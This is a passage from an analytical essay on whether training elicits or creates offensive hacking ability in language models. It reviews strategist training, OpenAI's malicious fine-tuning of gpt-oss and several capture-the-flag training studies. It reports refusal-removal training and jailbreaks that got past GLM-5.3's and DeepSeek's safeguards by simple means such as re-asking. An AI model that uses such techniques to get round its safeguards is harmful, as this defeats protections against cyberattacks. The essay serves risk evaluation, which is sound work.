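The milestones suggest that learning to handle the benchmark, for instance by reminding the executor to submit something before time ran out, was only a minor factor in the strategist's improvement. Even with the untrained strategist, CyberGym had already accepted an input on almost every unsolved task. After training, the strategist's plans led the executors to the intended flaw more often. Across the three executors, the number of tasks that ended in the wrong crash fell from 62 to 35, and full reproductions rose from 352 to 431.

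However, the comparison with the untrained strategist makes training look more useful than it was. All three executors did better when they used the records to revise their own approach than when the untrained strategist directed them. Part of the gain of 12 to 15 points therefore came from no longer having a weak strategist make the executors worse. Compared with executors that directed themselves, the trained strategist added 7.0 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 7.5 for GPT-5.5 and 4.0 for GLM 5.1. The gain for GLM 5.1 is eight tasks out of 200, which could be chance.

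The untrained strategist also seems to have had fewer attempts. With GPT-5.4 mini, it solved 90 tasks and left 110 unsolved. Eight attempts at each unsolved task and at least one at each solved task would total at least 970, but Du and colleagues count only 924. The count for GLM 5.1 also falls short. Some unsolved tasks must have ended before the eighth attempt, which gives the trained strategist a small unfair advantage.

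How far the skill transfers is uncertain. The researchers kept the test tasks out of training but did not withhold whole projects, and CyberGym takes more than a third of its tasks from ten projects. The strategist may well have trained on a different flaw in the same software it was tested on, and could have learned something about how that software reads its input. Du and colleagues left over 1,000 CyberGym tasks out of both training and testing, so a test on unfamiliar projects should be possible.

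### Did the executor only need direction?

For GPT-5.5, much of the ability was clearly there already. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 81.8% on CyberGym without Mastermind's strategist, 2.7 points below its score with the trained one. In Du and colleagues' set-up, the same model solved 23.5% of tasks on its first attempt. OpenAI used the highest reasoning effort in a research environment, while Du and colleagues set a 15-minute limit and reached the model through an ordinary subscription. The two scores also may not cover the same tasks. Even so, the 58-point gap between them is far larger than anything the strategist's training added. A strategist that raises GPT-5.5 to 84.5% under a tight time limit therefore seems to bring out existing ability with fewer resources.

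Results with GPT-5.4 mini support the same conclusion. On the first attempt, with no records to consult, the trained strategist raised success from 22.0% to 35.0%. When the researchers allowed eight attempts but still withheld the records, it raised success only from 42.5% to 45.5%, so its lead shrank from 13 points to three. This resembles the pattern that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics and code. However, eight attempts is a small number, and Du and colleagues ran this comparison with only one executor.

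They also tested how much a good plan could help GPT-5.4 mini. It solved 23.5% of tasks in this experiment with no plan and 24.0% with a plan from an untrained model. It solved 39.5% when the model writing the plan could see the crash report and the developers' fix, but only 32.0% when GPT-5.4 mini received CyberGym's solution material directly. It could therefore solve many more tasks with suitable directions, and working out those directions was a separate skill from following them.

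Written instructions can also supply direction, without training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026, *CyberFactory*; not the Cisco team) gave GLM 5.2 general instructions for analysing a vulnerability. They told the model to inspect the code, explore possible inputs with suitable techniques, check the evidence and revise. With the instructions, it solved 46.5% of CyberGym tasks with 15 minutes for each, up from 43.3% with an hour for each. Its use of the recommended kind of exploration rose from under 4% of attempts to nearly all of them. GLM 5.2 evidently could already use these techniques but seldom did so without the instructions.

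The CyberFactory team then fine-tuned another model, Qwen 3.5, on successful runs that followed the instructions. Its single-attempt score rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, and it no longer needed the instructions. This gain is much larger but harder to interpret, because the examples came from GLM 5.2, a stronger model on this benchmark, and the training changed how Qwen carried out its plans as well as how it made them. Planning and execution are also hard to separate in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on vulnerability reproduction to train the whole agent.

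### Or did the strategist learn something new?

Some evidence also suggests that training added capability. After training, the 35-billion-parameter strategist gave GPT-5.5 better directions than GPT-5.5 produced by revising its own failures. If GPT-5.5 already had all the necessary judgement, it is a little surprising that the records of those failures were not enough to bring it out. The strategist had also learned from thousands of attempts which plans work on this kind of software. Each pass through the 260 training tasks required 4,160 attempts, and their outcomes were information that neither model had at the start.

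Du and colleagues write that the method "does not create new execution capabilities", and offer this as reassurance. This follows because they froze the executor. But an attack requires choosing an approach as well as carrying it out, so a new ability to plan could give the planner and executor together a new ability to attack.

The fine-tuning stage makes the source of the gain harder to trace. Before reinforcement learning, the strategist learned to imitate plans from other agents, and Du and colleagues do not say which models those agents used. If the models were stronger than any of the executors, the plans may have brought in outside knowledge. If they were the executors themselves, fine-tuning may only have moved their existing judgement into a smaller model. Du and colleagues did not test the strategist separately between the two stages, so the contribution of reinforcement learning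 is also unknown.

On balance, elicitation explains most of the result for GPT-5.5. The case is weaker for GPT-5.4 mini and GLM 5.1, because no comparable score shows what they can do with more time and effort. These two models may have needed only direction, but the main evidence for this is the first-attempt results, which cover only one of them.

The method could still be harmful even if it only brings out capabilities the executor already has. Mastermind's researchers never needed access to the executors' weights, so the method gives outsiders a partial way around the restriction of private weights. The approach also works outside security. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), researchers trained a small advisor with a cheap model and then used it to steer a frontier model. But the executor's safeguards still apply, and in a preliminary run Claude Opus 4.8 refused a CyberGym task before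 doing any useful work.

### The comparison that would decide it

The most informative experiment would give the untrained pair many more attempts, with access to the records, at the tasks that only the trained pair solved. A fair comparison would count the attempts used in training. One training pass used 4,160 attempts. Spread over the 200 test tasks, that is about 21 extra attempts per task, or 29 with the original eight. If the untrained pair solved most of the remaining tasks within 29 attempts, training would have been a convenient substitute for more attempts. If it still failed after a hundred or more, there would be much stronger evidence that the strategist had learned something new.

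This would not be very expensive. Du and colleagues estimate that 1,600 attempts by GPT-5.4 mini without a strategist would cost about $550 at public prices. At that rate, 128 attempts at every test task would cost roughly $8,800, and a study limited to the disputed tasks would cost much less.

Letting the executors work for longer than 15 minutes would also help, as would giving the untrained strategist written instructions like CyberFactory's. An attacker could do either without training anything. If either closed the gap, training the strategist would have added little beyond what ordinary elicitation could achieve.

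## OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

In 2025 OpenAI trained the attacking model itself, a more direct experiment than that of Du and colleagues, who left the attacker unchanged. OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, as an open-weight model, so it would be unable to monitor how people used the model or withdraw it later. Before the release, its team tried to train the most dangerous version of the model that it could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

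The training barely improved the model's ability to attack computer systems. This is the best-resourced published test of the argument that such training adds little risk, and the result seems to support that argument. But a model can fail to improve either because this kind of training does little or because earlier training has already produced most of the gains it can offer.

### The imagined attacker

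The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the team used the same reinforcement learning methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which few real attackers could match.

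OpenAI assesses danger using its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes. OpenAI had already judged o3, then one of its best closed models, to be below High in biology and cybersecurity. If the maliciously trained gpt-oss remained weaker than o3, it would presumably be below High too.

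The attacker could train the model in two ways. The first removes its refusals. OpenAI trains its models to decline harmful requests, so the team added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with them. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The second raises the model's skill in one domain by giving it relevant tasks to practise and tools to use.

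Removing a model's refusals and training it further can both raise its test score, but only further training can create a capability. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses them all. It scores 0%, then 60% once it stops refusing, although it has learned nothing new. Removing refusals can still increase the risk, because people can now get those answers. But it's easy to do, and "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already available. Anyone assessing such a model before release should therefore assume that someone will remove its refusals, and ask what further training could add.

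### Practice on hacking challenges

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions. In these exercises, the solver must break a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string. The challenges were at high-school, college or unstated levels and covered areas including cryptography, web applications and the analysis of unfamiliar programs. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools.

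The model also had a web browser, which it could have used to cheat by looking up published solutions to old challenges. The team blocked every website they could find that held solutions or source code for the challenges, along with any page that contained the hidden string. They saw no cheating. They used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and withheld the professional-level challenges for the final test.

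On those professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than before, but within the confidence interval of the old score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the trained model three percentage points below o3. These scores are pass@12, so the model had 12 chances at each challenge.

The experiment rules out a large gain more convincingly than a small one, because the results are noisy enough that they could easily hide a real improvement of a few points. Wallace and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each challenge, so the intervals account for luck in the attempts but not in which challenges the test included. The team also calls them 95% intervals, but describes taking the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would give 90% intervals.

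The team then tested the models on five simulated computer networks, in which an attacker has to combine several steps to reach a goal. In one, the attacker has to exploit several weaknesses in an online shop and move between machines. OpenAI rated four of the networks easy and one medium, and Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional could solve all five. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0%.

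Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success when they received a rough plan as a hint, whereas the model card reports none. The paper covers tests of a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card covers tests of the released one, which may explain the difference. The model card reports 30 trials for each test. Thirty failures in a row on one network are compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%.

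### Imitation, selection and repetition

Reinforcement learning might have been the wrong method, so the team tried others. They first used supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by an internal model, a precursor to o3. They also had gpt-oss reword those attempts in its own style, in case the unfamiliar phrasing was hindering training. Neither version helped, which is more surprising than the failure of reinforcement learning, since a model can learn methods from worked examples that it would not find by itself. But the examples came only from the high-school challenges and those with no stated level, which may have involved little of what a professional challenge requires.

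The team also had the model propose several possible next actions at each step and choose the best, which produced only a small gain. According to Wallace and colleagues, none of these additional methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss to o3's level.

An attacker could also just keep trying. To estimate how many attempts this would take, the team fitted a curve to the model's scores:

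pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and 100 attempts give the same chance of success as 10 independent ones. Wallace and colleagues estimate from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

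This figure is rough. If α is no greater than 1, the formula implies that reaching 50% takes at most half as many attempts as reaching 75%, so 184 at most. But elsewhere the paper puts the number needed for 50% in the hundreds.

Whether 367 attempts is reassuring depends on the target, as Wei and colleagues argued about repeated attempts in general. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced attacker could make that many while searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws, but they expect the number to deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

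The estimate also makes the training's failure harder to explain. If gpt-oss can solve most professional challenges within a few hundred attempts, it already has the ability, though it rarely succeeds on any one attempt. In mathematics, reinforcement learning is good at making rare successes common, but here it hardly did so, at least on challenges harder than the ones the model had practised.

### Why the training changed so little

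One reason Wallace and colleagues give is that the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not bring out any hidden ability. Another is that browsing didn't help much. Even after training, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

Most of the failures OpenAI observed had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its tools would run, wasted time on slow commands, formatted tool calls incorrectly and abandoned promising approaches too early. Sometimes it quit and guessed the answer. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent, so the team was not surprised that practice on security challenges failed to fix these faults.

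This diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on the failures the team noticed, not on a controlled comparison. If it is right, the result supports the reassuring argument's conclusion more than its premise that training only makes existing knowledge easier to reach. The model did not become a good attacker when OpenAI tried to bring the ability out. It lacked the ability to manage a long task and recover from setbacks, which an attacker needs in addition to facts, according to the opposing argument.

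These abilities may still be trainable despite this result. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved recovery and persistence in agents doing other kinds of task. Training on 264 hacking challenges may be a poor way to teach these abilities, and better general training might improve a model's ability to attack more than further security practice would.

### Biology, where there was something to unlock

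The same team had more success in biology. They trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering biological questions, using public and internal datasets and material from experts. Because the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they also had o3 insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

The table gives the four main tests, with the expert scores that Wallace and colleagues and the OpenAI model card use for comparison. Some of the expert scores are those of a strong individual, while the one for tacit knowledge is the score for the answers most experts chose.

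| Test | What it measures | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below experts and o3 |
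| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below experts and o3 |

The most striking change was on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained one beat the experts. Much of this gain therefore came from the trained model's willingness to answer rather than from new knowledge of biology.

Refusals were rare on the other three tests, where the web browser could help. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and the loss of refusals together. Browsing gets information from the web and not from the model, so it is neither elicitation nor creation in the usual sense. The team thinks the model also became more skilled, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures, even though they had built extra training data for that task.

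OpenAI also considered how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the trained model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, when both could browse the web. OpenAI did not give the rival models any malicious training, so the comparison probably overstates how far ahead gpt-oss was.

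As a precaution, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets during pretraining. To see whether this made a difference, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. The two performed similarly on general tests. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with its general ability. They should have been lower if the missing material had mattered.

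This suggests that the facts these tests require appear many times in the pretraining data, so a model can learn them from half the biology data. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because gpt-oss and o4-mini also differ in other ways. A proper experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with all the biology data and once with half. Halving the data is also a much milder change than removing it, which other researchers have tried. OpenAI separately filtered out documents with hazardous content, and Wallace and colleagues accept that an attacker might gain something by training the model on those documents.

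### How far the result reaches

The cybersecurity result helps a developer judge what someone could add to gpt-oss after its release. It is much weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning can create an ability to attack, because the starting model had already had a great deal of that training. According to the model card, OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those it used for o3, on problems in programming, mathematics and science, and taught it to use tools. Any attack ability that this training created was already there when the experiment began.

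OpenAI could separate the two possibilities by running the same security training on a version of gpt-oss from before its general reinforcement learning. If that version improved a lot, it would suggest that security practice can teach much of what the general training taught, and that gpt-oss failed to improve because it had already learned those skills. If the earlier version also failed to improve, the case that security practice adds little would be much stronger. A large gain seems more likely, because other teams have improved smaller models far more by training them on security exercises.

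The training data were also limited. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the set of 264 challenges is small, and that it covers cryptography well but includes no real-world flaws that were unknown to the software's makers. Some of the challenges probably taught the model very little, since a model learns little from a task it nearly always solves. OpenAI no longer reports scores on the high-school challenges because they are too easy to be informative.

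The size of the training set cannot fully explain the result, however, because Du and colleagues trained their strategist on almost exactly the same number of tasks, 260, and saw a clear improvement. But they tested it on the same kind of tasks it had trained on, while OpenAI trained on easier challenges and tested on harder ones. The gpt-oss result may therefore reflect poor transfer from easy challenges to hard ones more than the limits of training.

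The team also gave the model only basic tools. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents did better with software that tracked their progress and delegated parts of the task to other agents. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its work badly, so such software might have helped it more than any of the training did.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to check the method before it released the model. One of them, the AI evaluation non-profit METR, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight, including five of the six urgent ones, and considers the sixth only partly addressed.

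Some of the changes were substantial. Further checks on ProtocolQA, which METR had requested, showed that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected the test and retested all the models. At METR's urging, the team also added training data more like ProtocolQA, which made the biology experiment a more serious attempt to reach the danger level.

OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to state clearly what would count as High. METR raised this again after reading the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore check that the trained gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 was below the threshold.

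OpenAI also lists three urgent recommendations from outside reviewers that it rejected. One was to let the model generate several candidates and select the best in every evaluation. OpenAI replied that it had already run some such experiments and expected little further gain. Its results on hacking challenges are consistent with this, but it is unclear how much the method would have helped on the simulated networks.

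For METR's review, OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was wise. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's public statement. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

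The review's focus on biology is a more important limitation for this dispute. Of the six urgent recommendations, two were specifically about biological tests, one covered both biology and cybersecurity, and none was specifically about the hacking challenges. The review therefore provides little assurance that OpenAI got as much as it could out of the cybersecurity training.

### Open-weight models since 2025

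OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, partly because of these results. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 concludes that the net new harm from the release "is limited". But Wallace and colleagues warned against looking only at marginal risk. If each open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total danger keeps growing.

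Open-weight models have since become far better at attacking computer systems. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss on different networks, and it solved none of them unaided, although OpenAI rated most of them easy.

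The simulated company had no staff or software defending it, and the model started with access to the network. Kimi K3 was also much less capable than the best closed models at a later stage of exploitation. In a test on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while those models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026, has gone further and attacked real software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 of computing. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also completed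 three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

Refusals hardly limit these models. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but independent testers had similar experiences with earlier models. In the tests behind AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

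None of this contradicts the 2025 experiment, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are new models, not further-trained versions of gpt-oss. But they show how quickly a finding about one model can lose its relevance to policy. An attacker in late 2026 has no reason to spend a seven-figure sum improving gpt-oss when a much stronger model is free to download.

The strongest closed models remain ahead of open-weight ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 about where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

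## Training small open models on capture-the-flag challenges

OpenAI's training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking challenges, but smaller teams have had clearer gains with smaller models and far less computing. In three experiments from 2025, teams trained open-weight models on capture-the-flag challenges. The experiments differed mainly in where the new information came from. One model learned only from its own successes, another team's models imitated stronger ones, and a third team rewarded a model for solving generated puzzles. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters and are now dated, so the differences between the experiments are more informative than the scores, which are little guide to what current systems can do.

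### Thirty-three of its own successes

Wei and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, tested how far an attacker could improve a model without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba, and worked mainly with InterCode CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a competition for high-school students. They excluded ten challenges that were broken or unsuitable, then used 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group. Before any further training, the model solved an average of 58% of the test challenges in a single attempt of up to 20 turns.

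For the self-training experiment, the model tried each development challenge once and solved 33. Wei and colleagues split these successes into 181 examples, each pairing the situation so far with the model's next response, and fine-tuned the model on them. Some earlier self-training methods also show a model how it should have handled its failures. The researchers left this out, so the only outside information the model received was which of its attempts had worked.

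After five passes through the examples, the model beat its original version on the unseen test challenges at every number of attempts the researchers tried, though they plot the gain without giving a figure. After ten passes, the model was better at solving the development challenges on the first attempt, but its solutions were less varied, and its pass@k at larger values of k fell on both sets of challenges. Fine-tuning on successes makes those responses more likely and all others less likely, so too much of it removes unusual approaches that might have solved a hard challenge on a later attempt.

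The improvement after five passes does not show that the model gained a new ability. Wei and colleagues made 12 attempts at each challenge, too few to show what the untrained model could do with hundreds of attempts. The test also had only 36 challenges.

The study is better known for its finding that an attacker could raise the model's performance by more than 40% for under $36 of computing. The researchers tested each method separately on the same budget of eight hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The largest gain came from refining prompts, which involved no training. After each failure, the same model read the record of its attempt and wrote advice for the next one, including something to stop doing and up to three things to try. The budget allowed at most 15 rounds of this. Self-training used 7.1 of the eight hours, leaving enough time for about three attempts at each challenge.

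The 40% is a relative gain, from 58% to above 81%. It also compares one attempt with as many as 15, so some of the gain came from trying again. Refined prompts still did better than plain repetition, even though the same budget would have allowed 33 plain attempts.

This strongly supports the elicitation reading. The researchers did not change the model's parameters, and the advice came from the model itself, so the model already had what it needed to solve the extra challenges once it got feedback on its failures. The method was also cheap enough for almost anyone to use, as the reassuring argument's third premise requires. However, it works only on targets that an attacker can reset and try again. Solutions to high-school challenges are also easy to find online, so the model may well have read some of them in pretraining. That would make its ability to solve these challenges easier to bring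 out than its ability to attack an unfamiliar system.

### Imitating stronger models

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, trained models on the successful attempts of stronger ones. The team, at Monash University and Amazon, took 658 old competition challenges from an archive at Arizona State University and built software to run them automatically. Two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, tried each challenge six times and together solved 274. The researchers removed duplicates, kept at most two successes per challenge, and used the remaining 486 to fine-tune three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

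The table shows the share of challenges that each model solved in a single attempt, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 high-school challenges) | 41.8% → 53.8% | 60.4% → 71.4% | 65.9% → 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (192 university challenges) | 1.6% → 4.2% | 2.6% → 5.7% | 4.7% → 10.4% |
| Cybench (40 professional challenges) | 5.0% → 10.0% | 12.5% → 17.5% | 5.0% → 17.5% |
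| All 323 challenges | 13.3% → 18.9% | 20.1% → 25.7% | 22.0% → 31.9% |

Every score rose with training, but the trained models still failed most of the harder challenges. The largest relative gain was on Cybench, where the 32B model solved about seven of 40 challenges, up from two. The real gain was probably smaller, because the 32B model scored lower than the 14B model before training, which suggests bad luck.

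Imitating a stronger model can teach a model things that self-training cannot. In self-training, a model learns from its own successful attempts, which contain only moves it has already made. A stronger model's successful attempts show which tool to use, how to interpret the output and what to do when something fails, including on challenges the weaker model could never have solved. Fine-tuning on these attempts can make those moves common even if the weaker model would almost never have produced them.

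But imitation doesn't always add ability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. When allowed 256 attempts, a version that had learned from a stronger DeepSeek model solved 70.0% of the problems in a 2025 competition, compared with 56.7% for the original, a difference of four problems out of 30. The researchers also trained a version to adopt the style of reasoning without receiving new knowledge. It did better than the original when given a few attempts, but the advantage disappeared with more. They concluded that imitation extends what a model can solve only when the teacher supplies knowledge the student lacked. This qualifies the earlier finding of Yue and colleagues, who credited the gains from imitation to new patterns of reasoning.

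CTF-Dojo's training could have given the student models new knowledge from human experts. The researchers gave the teacher models human-written solutions to 150 of the challenges as hints, which raised Qwen3-Coder's success rate from 23.9% to 32.5%. They removed the hints before training the students and checked a sample of the records for remaining traces of the text. But an attempt that succeeded because of a hint still follows the approach the hint suggested, so the students could have learned that approach from the teachers' attempts.

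The students also improved fairly steadily as the researchers added examples. The 14B model had not improved after 100 examples, scoring 19.8% against 20.1% before training. By the standard Donoway and colleagues proposed, this looks more like learning a skill than responding to a hint about which skill to use.

On the other hand, the 32B student scored 31.9% across all 323 challenges, higher than both its teachers, DeepSeek-V3-0324 (30.3%) and Qwen3-Coder (24.5%). Even when it learned only from Qwen3-Coder, it scored 29.4%. This is possible partly because the student was trained only on its teachers' successes, some of which had benefited from hints. But a student that overtakes its teacher after a few hundred examples probably had much of the necessary ability already. Before training, Qwen3-32B could solve 17.2% of the CTF-Dojo challenges without hints, not far below Qwen3-Coder's 23.9%.

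Cyber-Zero, an earlier project by the same team, provides similar evidence. It trained the same Qwen3 models on 9,464 synthetic attempts, produced without running real challenges. Its 32B model scored 33.4%, only 1.5 points above CTF-Dojo's, despite training on almost 20 times as many examples. Verified examples may be more useful than synthetic ones, but a few hundred examples may also have been enough to bring out most of what the model could do.

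Zhuo and colleagues could have separated these explanations by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own successes. It had solved roughly 113 of the training challenges unaided, more than three times the number of successes in the Princeton experiment. If self-training had improved the model about as much as imitating stronger teachers did, the teachers would have been helpful but not necessary. A larger gain from imitation would have been good evidence that the teachers passed on something new.

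### Rewards for solving generated puzzles

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, trained their model without worked solutions. Their Random-Crypto program generates each puzzle by choosing one of 50 kinds of weak encryption or similar flaw, randomizing its details and using it to hide a string. They generated 5,000 puzzles for training and another 50, which they checked by hand, for testing.

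The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single graphics chip using group-relative policy optimisation, the algorithm that Du and colleagues later adapted for Mastermind. At each of 250 training steps, the model made eight attempts at each of four puzzles, about 8,000 attempts in all. It could run Python code up to four times per attempt. It received 1 point for the right answer, 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a valid request to run code and 0.1 for putting its answer in the right format.

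They tried training with hints, without hints, and with hints for only about the first half. The table gives pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts. PicoCTF is a set of 120 hacking challenges in six categories. The quiz has 135 multiple-choice questions on cryptography.

| Training | Random-Crypto | picoCTF | Cryptography quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% or 35% | 7% | 4% |
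| Without hints | 88% | 8% | 3% |
| With hints | 90% | 18% | 4% |
| Hints at first, then none | 90% | 18% | 19% |

The paper gives two starting scores for Random-Crypto, 35% in its introduction and 10% in its results. The 10% score seems to cover test puzzles of all difficulties, whereas the scores after training cover only easy ones. The training records also make 35% more plausible for easy puzzles. The model solved about 10% of them per attempt at the start of training, so a pass@8 of 10% would mean that it solved the same few puzzles on every attempt and no others. The gain is large either way, but it could be 53 points rather than 78.

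The model was still unreliable after training. The version trained without hints solved 88% of the puzzles at least once in eight attempts, but only 24% at least five times. Its success rate per attempt rose from about 10% to 30% during training. If the untrained model had a 10% chance on every puzzle, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in 20 attempts. It would really have needed more attempts, because some puzzles were surely harder for it than others, but it clearly had some of the ability before training.

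#### How much was better use of tools?

At first, the model often wrote code that would have found the answer but invented an answer in the same message, which ended the attempt before the code could run. Muzsai and colleagues added penalties for such behaviour. The share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps. The share of answers in the right format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50 steps.

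If a successful attempt needs both working code and a correctly formatted answer, and the two are independent, the improvements in code and formatting alone would make success about 2.9 times as common. The actual increase was threefold. This estimate is rough because the same attempts probably tended to fail on both counts. It also doesn't fit the timing very well, because the success rate kept rising gradually throughout training, long after most of the improvement in formatting and code. The model may also have become better at choosing how to attack a cipher. Still, better use of tools and better-formatted answers probably explain a good deal of the gain.

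Tools made a similar difference to OpenAI's o3, a stronger model that the team did not train. It solved 32% of the 50 test puzzles without Python and 92% with it.

#### Did the skill transfer?

The best evidence of transfer is the improvement on picoCTF, where the two versions trained with hints solved about 13 more challenges. The version trained without hints, which was the most consistent on Random-Crypto, hardly improved. It is unclear how far the transfer went, because picoCTF includes cryptography and the paper doesn't break down the gain by category. The extra successes may have come largely from the kind of task the model had practised. The agent also couldn't efficiently handle the files that come with 95 of the 120 challenges.

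On the quiz, the untrained model scored 4% and the best trained version 19%, counting a question as correct if at least one of eight attempts was right. Each question has between four and eight options, so if only one is right, random guessing would score between 66% and 90%. Scores this far below guessing must mainly reflect a failure to answer in the expected way, so the 15-point gain is poor evidence that the model learned more cryptography.

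### A failed attempt on web puzzles

Training on hacking puzzles can also fail to improve a model. TarantuBench is a set of 100 small web applications, each with a security flaw and a hidden string. An agent passes only if it submits the exact string, according to Inspect Evals' *TarantuBench*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tests hosted by the UK government. TarantuLabs, the project behind the benchmark, reports that it spent a week fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 14B on these puzzles, and that every version performed the same as the original or worse. The final version solved 2 of 19 held-out puzzles, compared with 3 for the original.

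A difference of one puzzle isn't evidence that training did harm, and a test of 19 puzzles could easily miss a modest improvement. The author's explanation of what went wrong is more useful. It appeared on Reddit in June 2026 and is reproduced in full on OffSeq's *How NOT to Train an Offensive Security AI Agent*. The author began with reinforcement learning but abandoned it, unsure whether the code was correct, then tried supervised fine-tuning on recorded solutions, which were badly prepared and came from too few puzzles. One lesson in the post is that 450 successes on two puzzles are not plenty of data. The author stopped because of the cost and regards the experiment as a failure of execution, not as evidence that the idea is wrong.

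Another lesson in the post is that a weak model won't learn much from a strong one unless it also trains on its own attempts. CTF-Dojo is a counterexample, since its student models improved by training only on other models' attempts. The range of examples may explain the difference, because CTF-Dojo's came from 274 challenges.

In August 2026 the same author released a second version of the benchmark with 10,000 generated applications, described in *ten thousand cyber labs for training and eval*. The new version addresses the shortage of data, but the author could not afford to train a model on it. The author also warns that a model trained mainly on these applications might learn security as the benchmark presents it, which could differ from real-world security.

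### What the training needs

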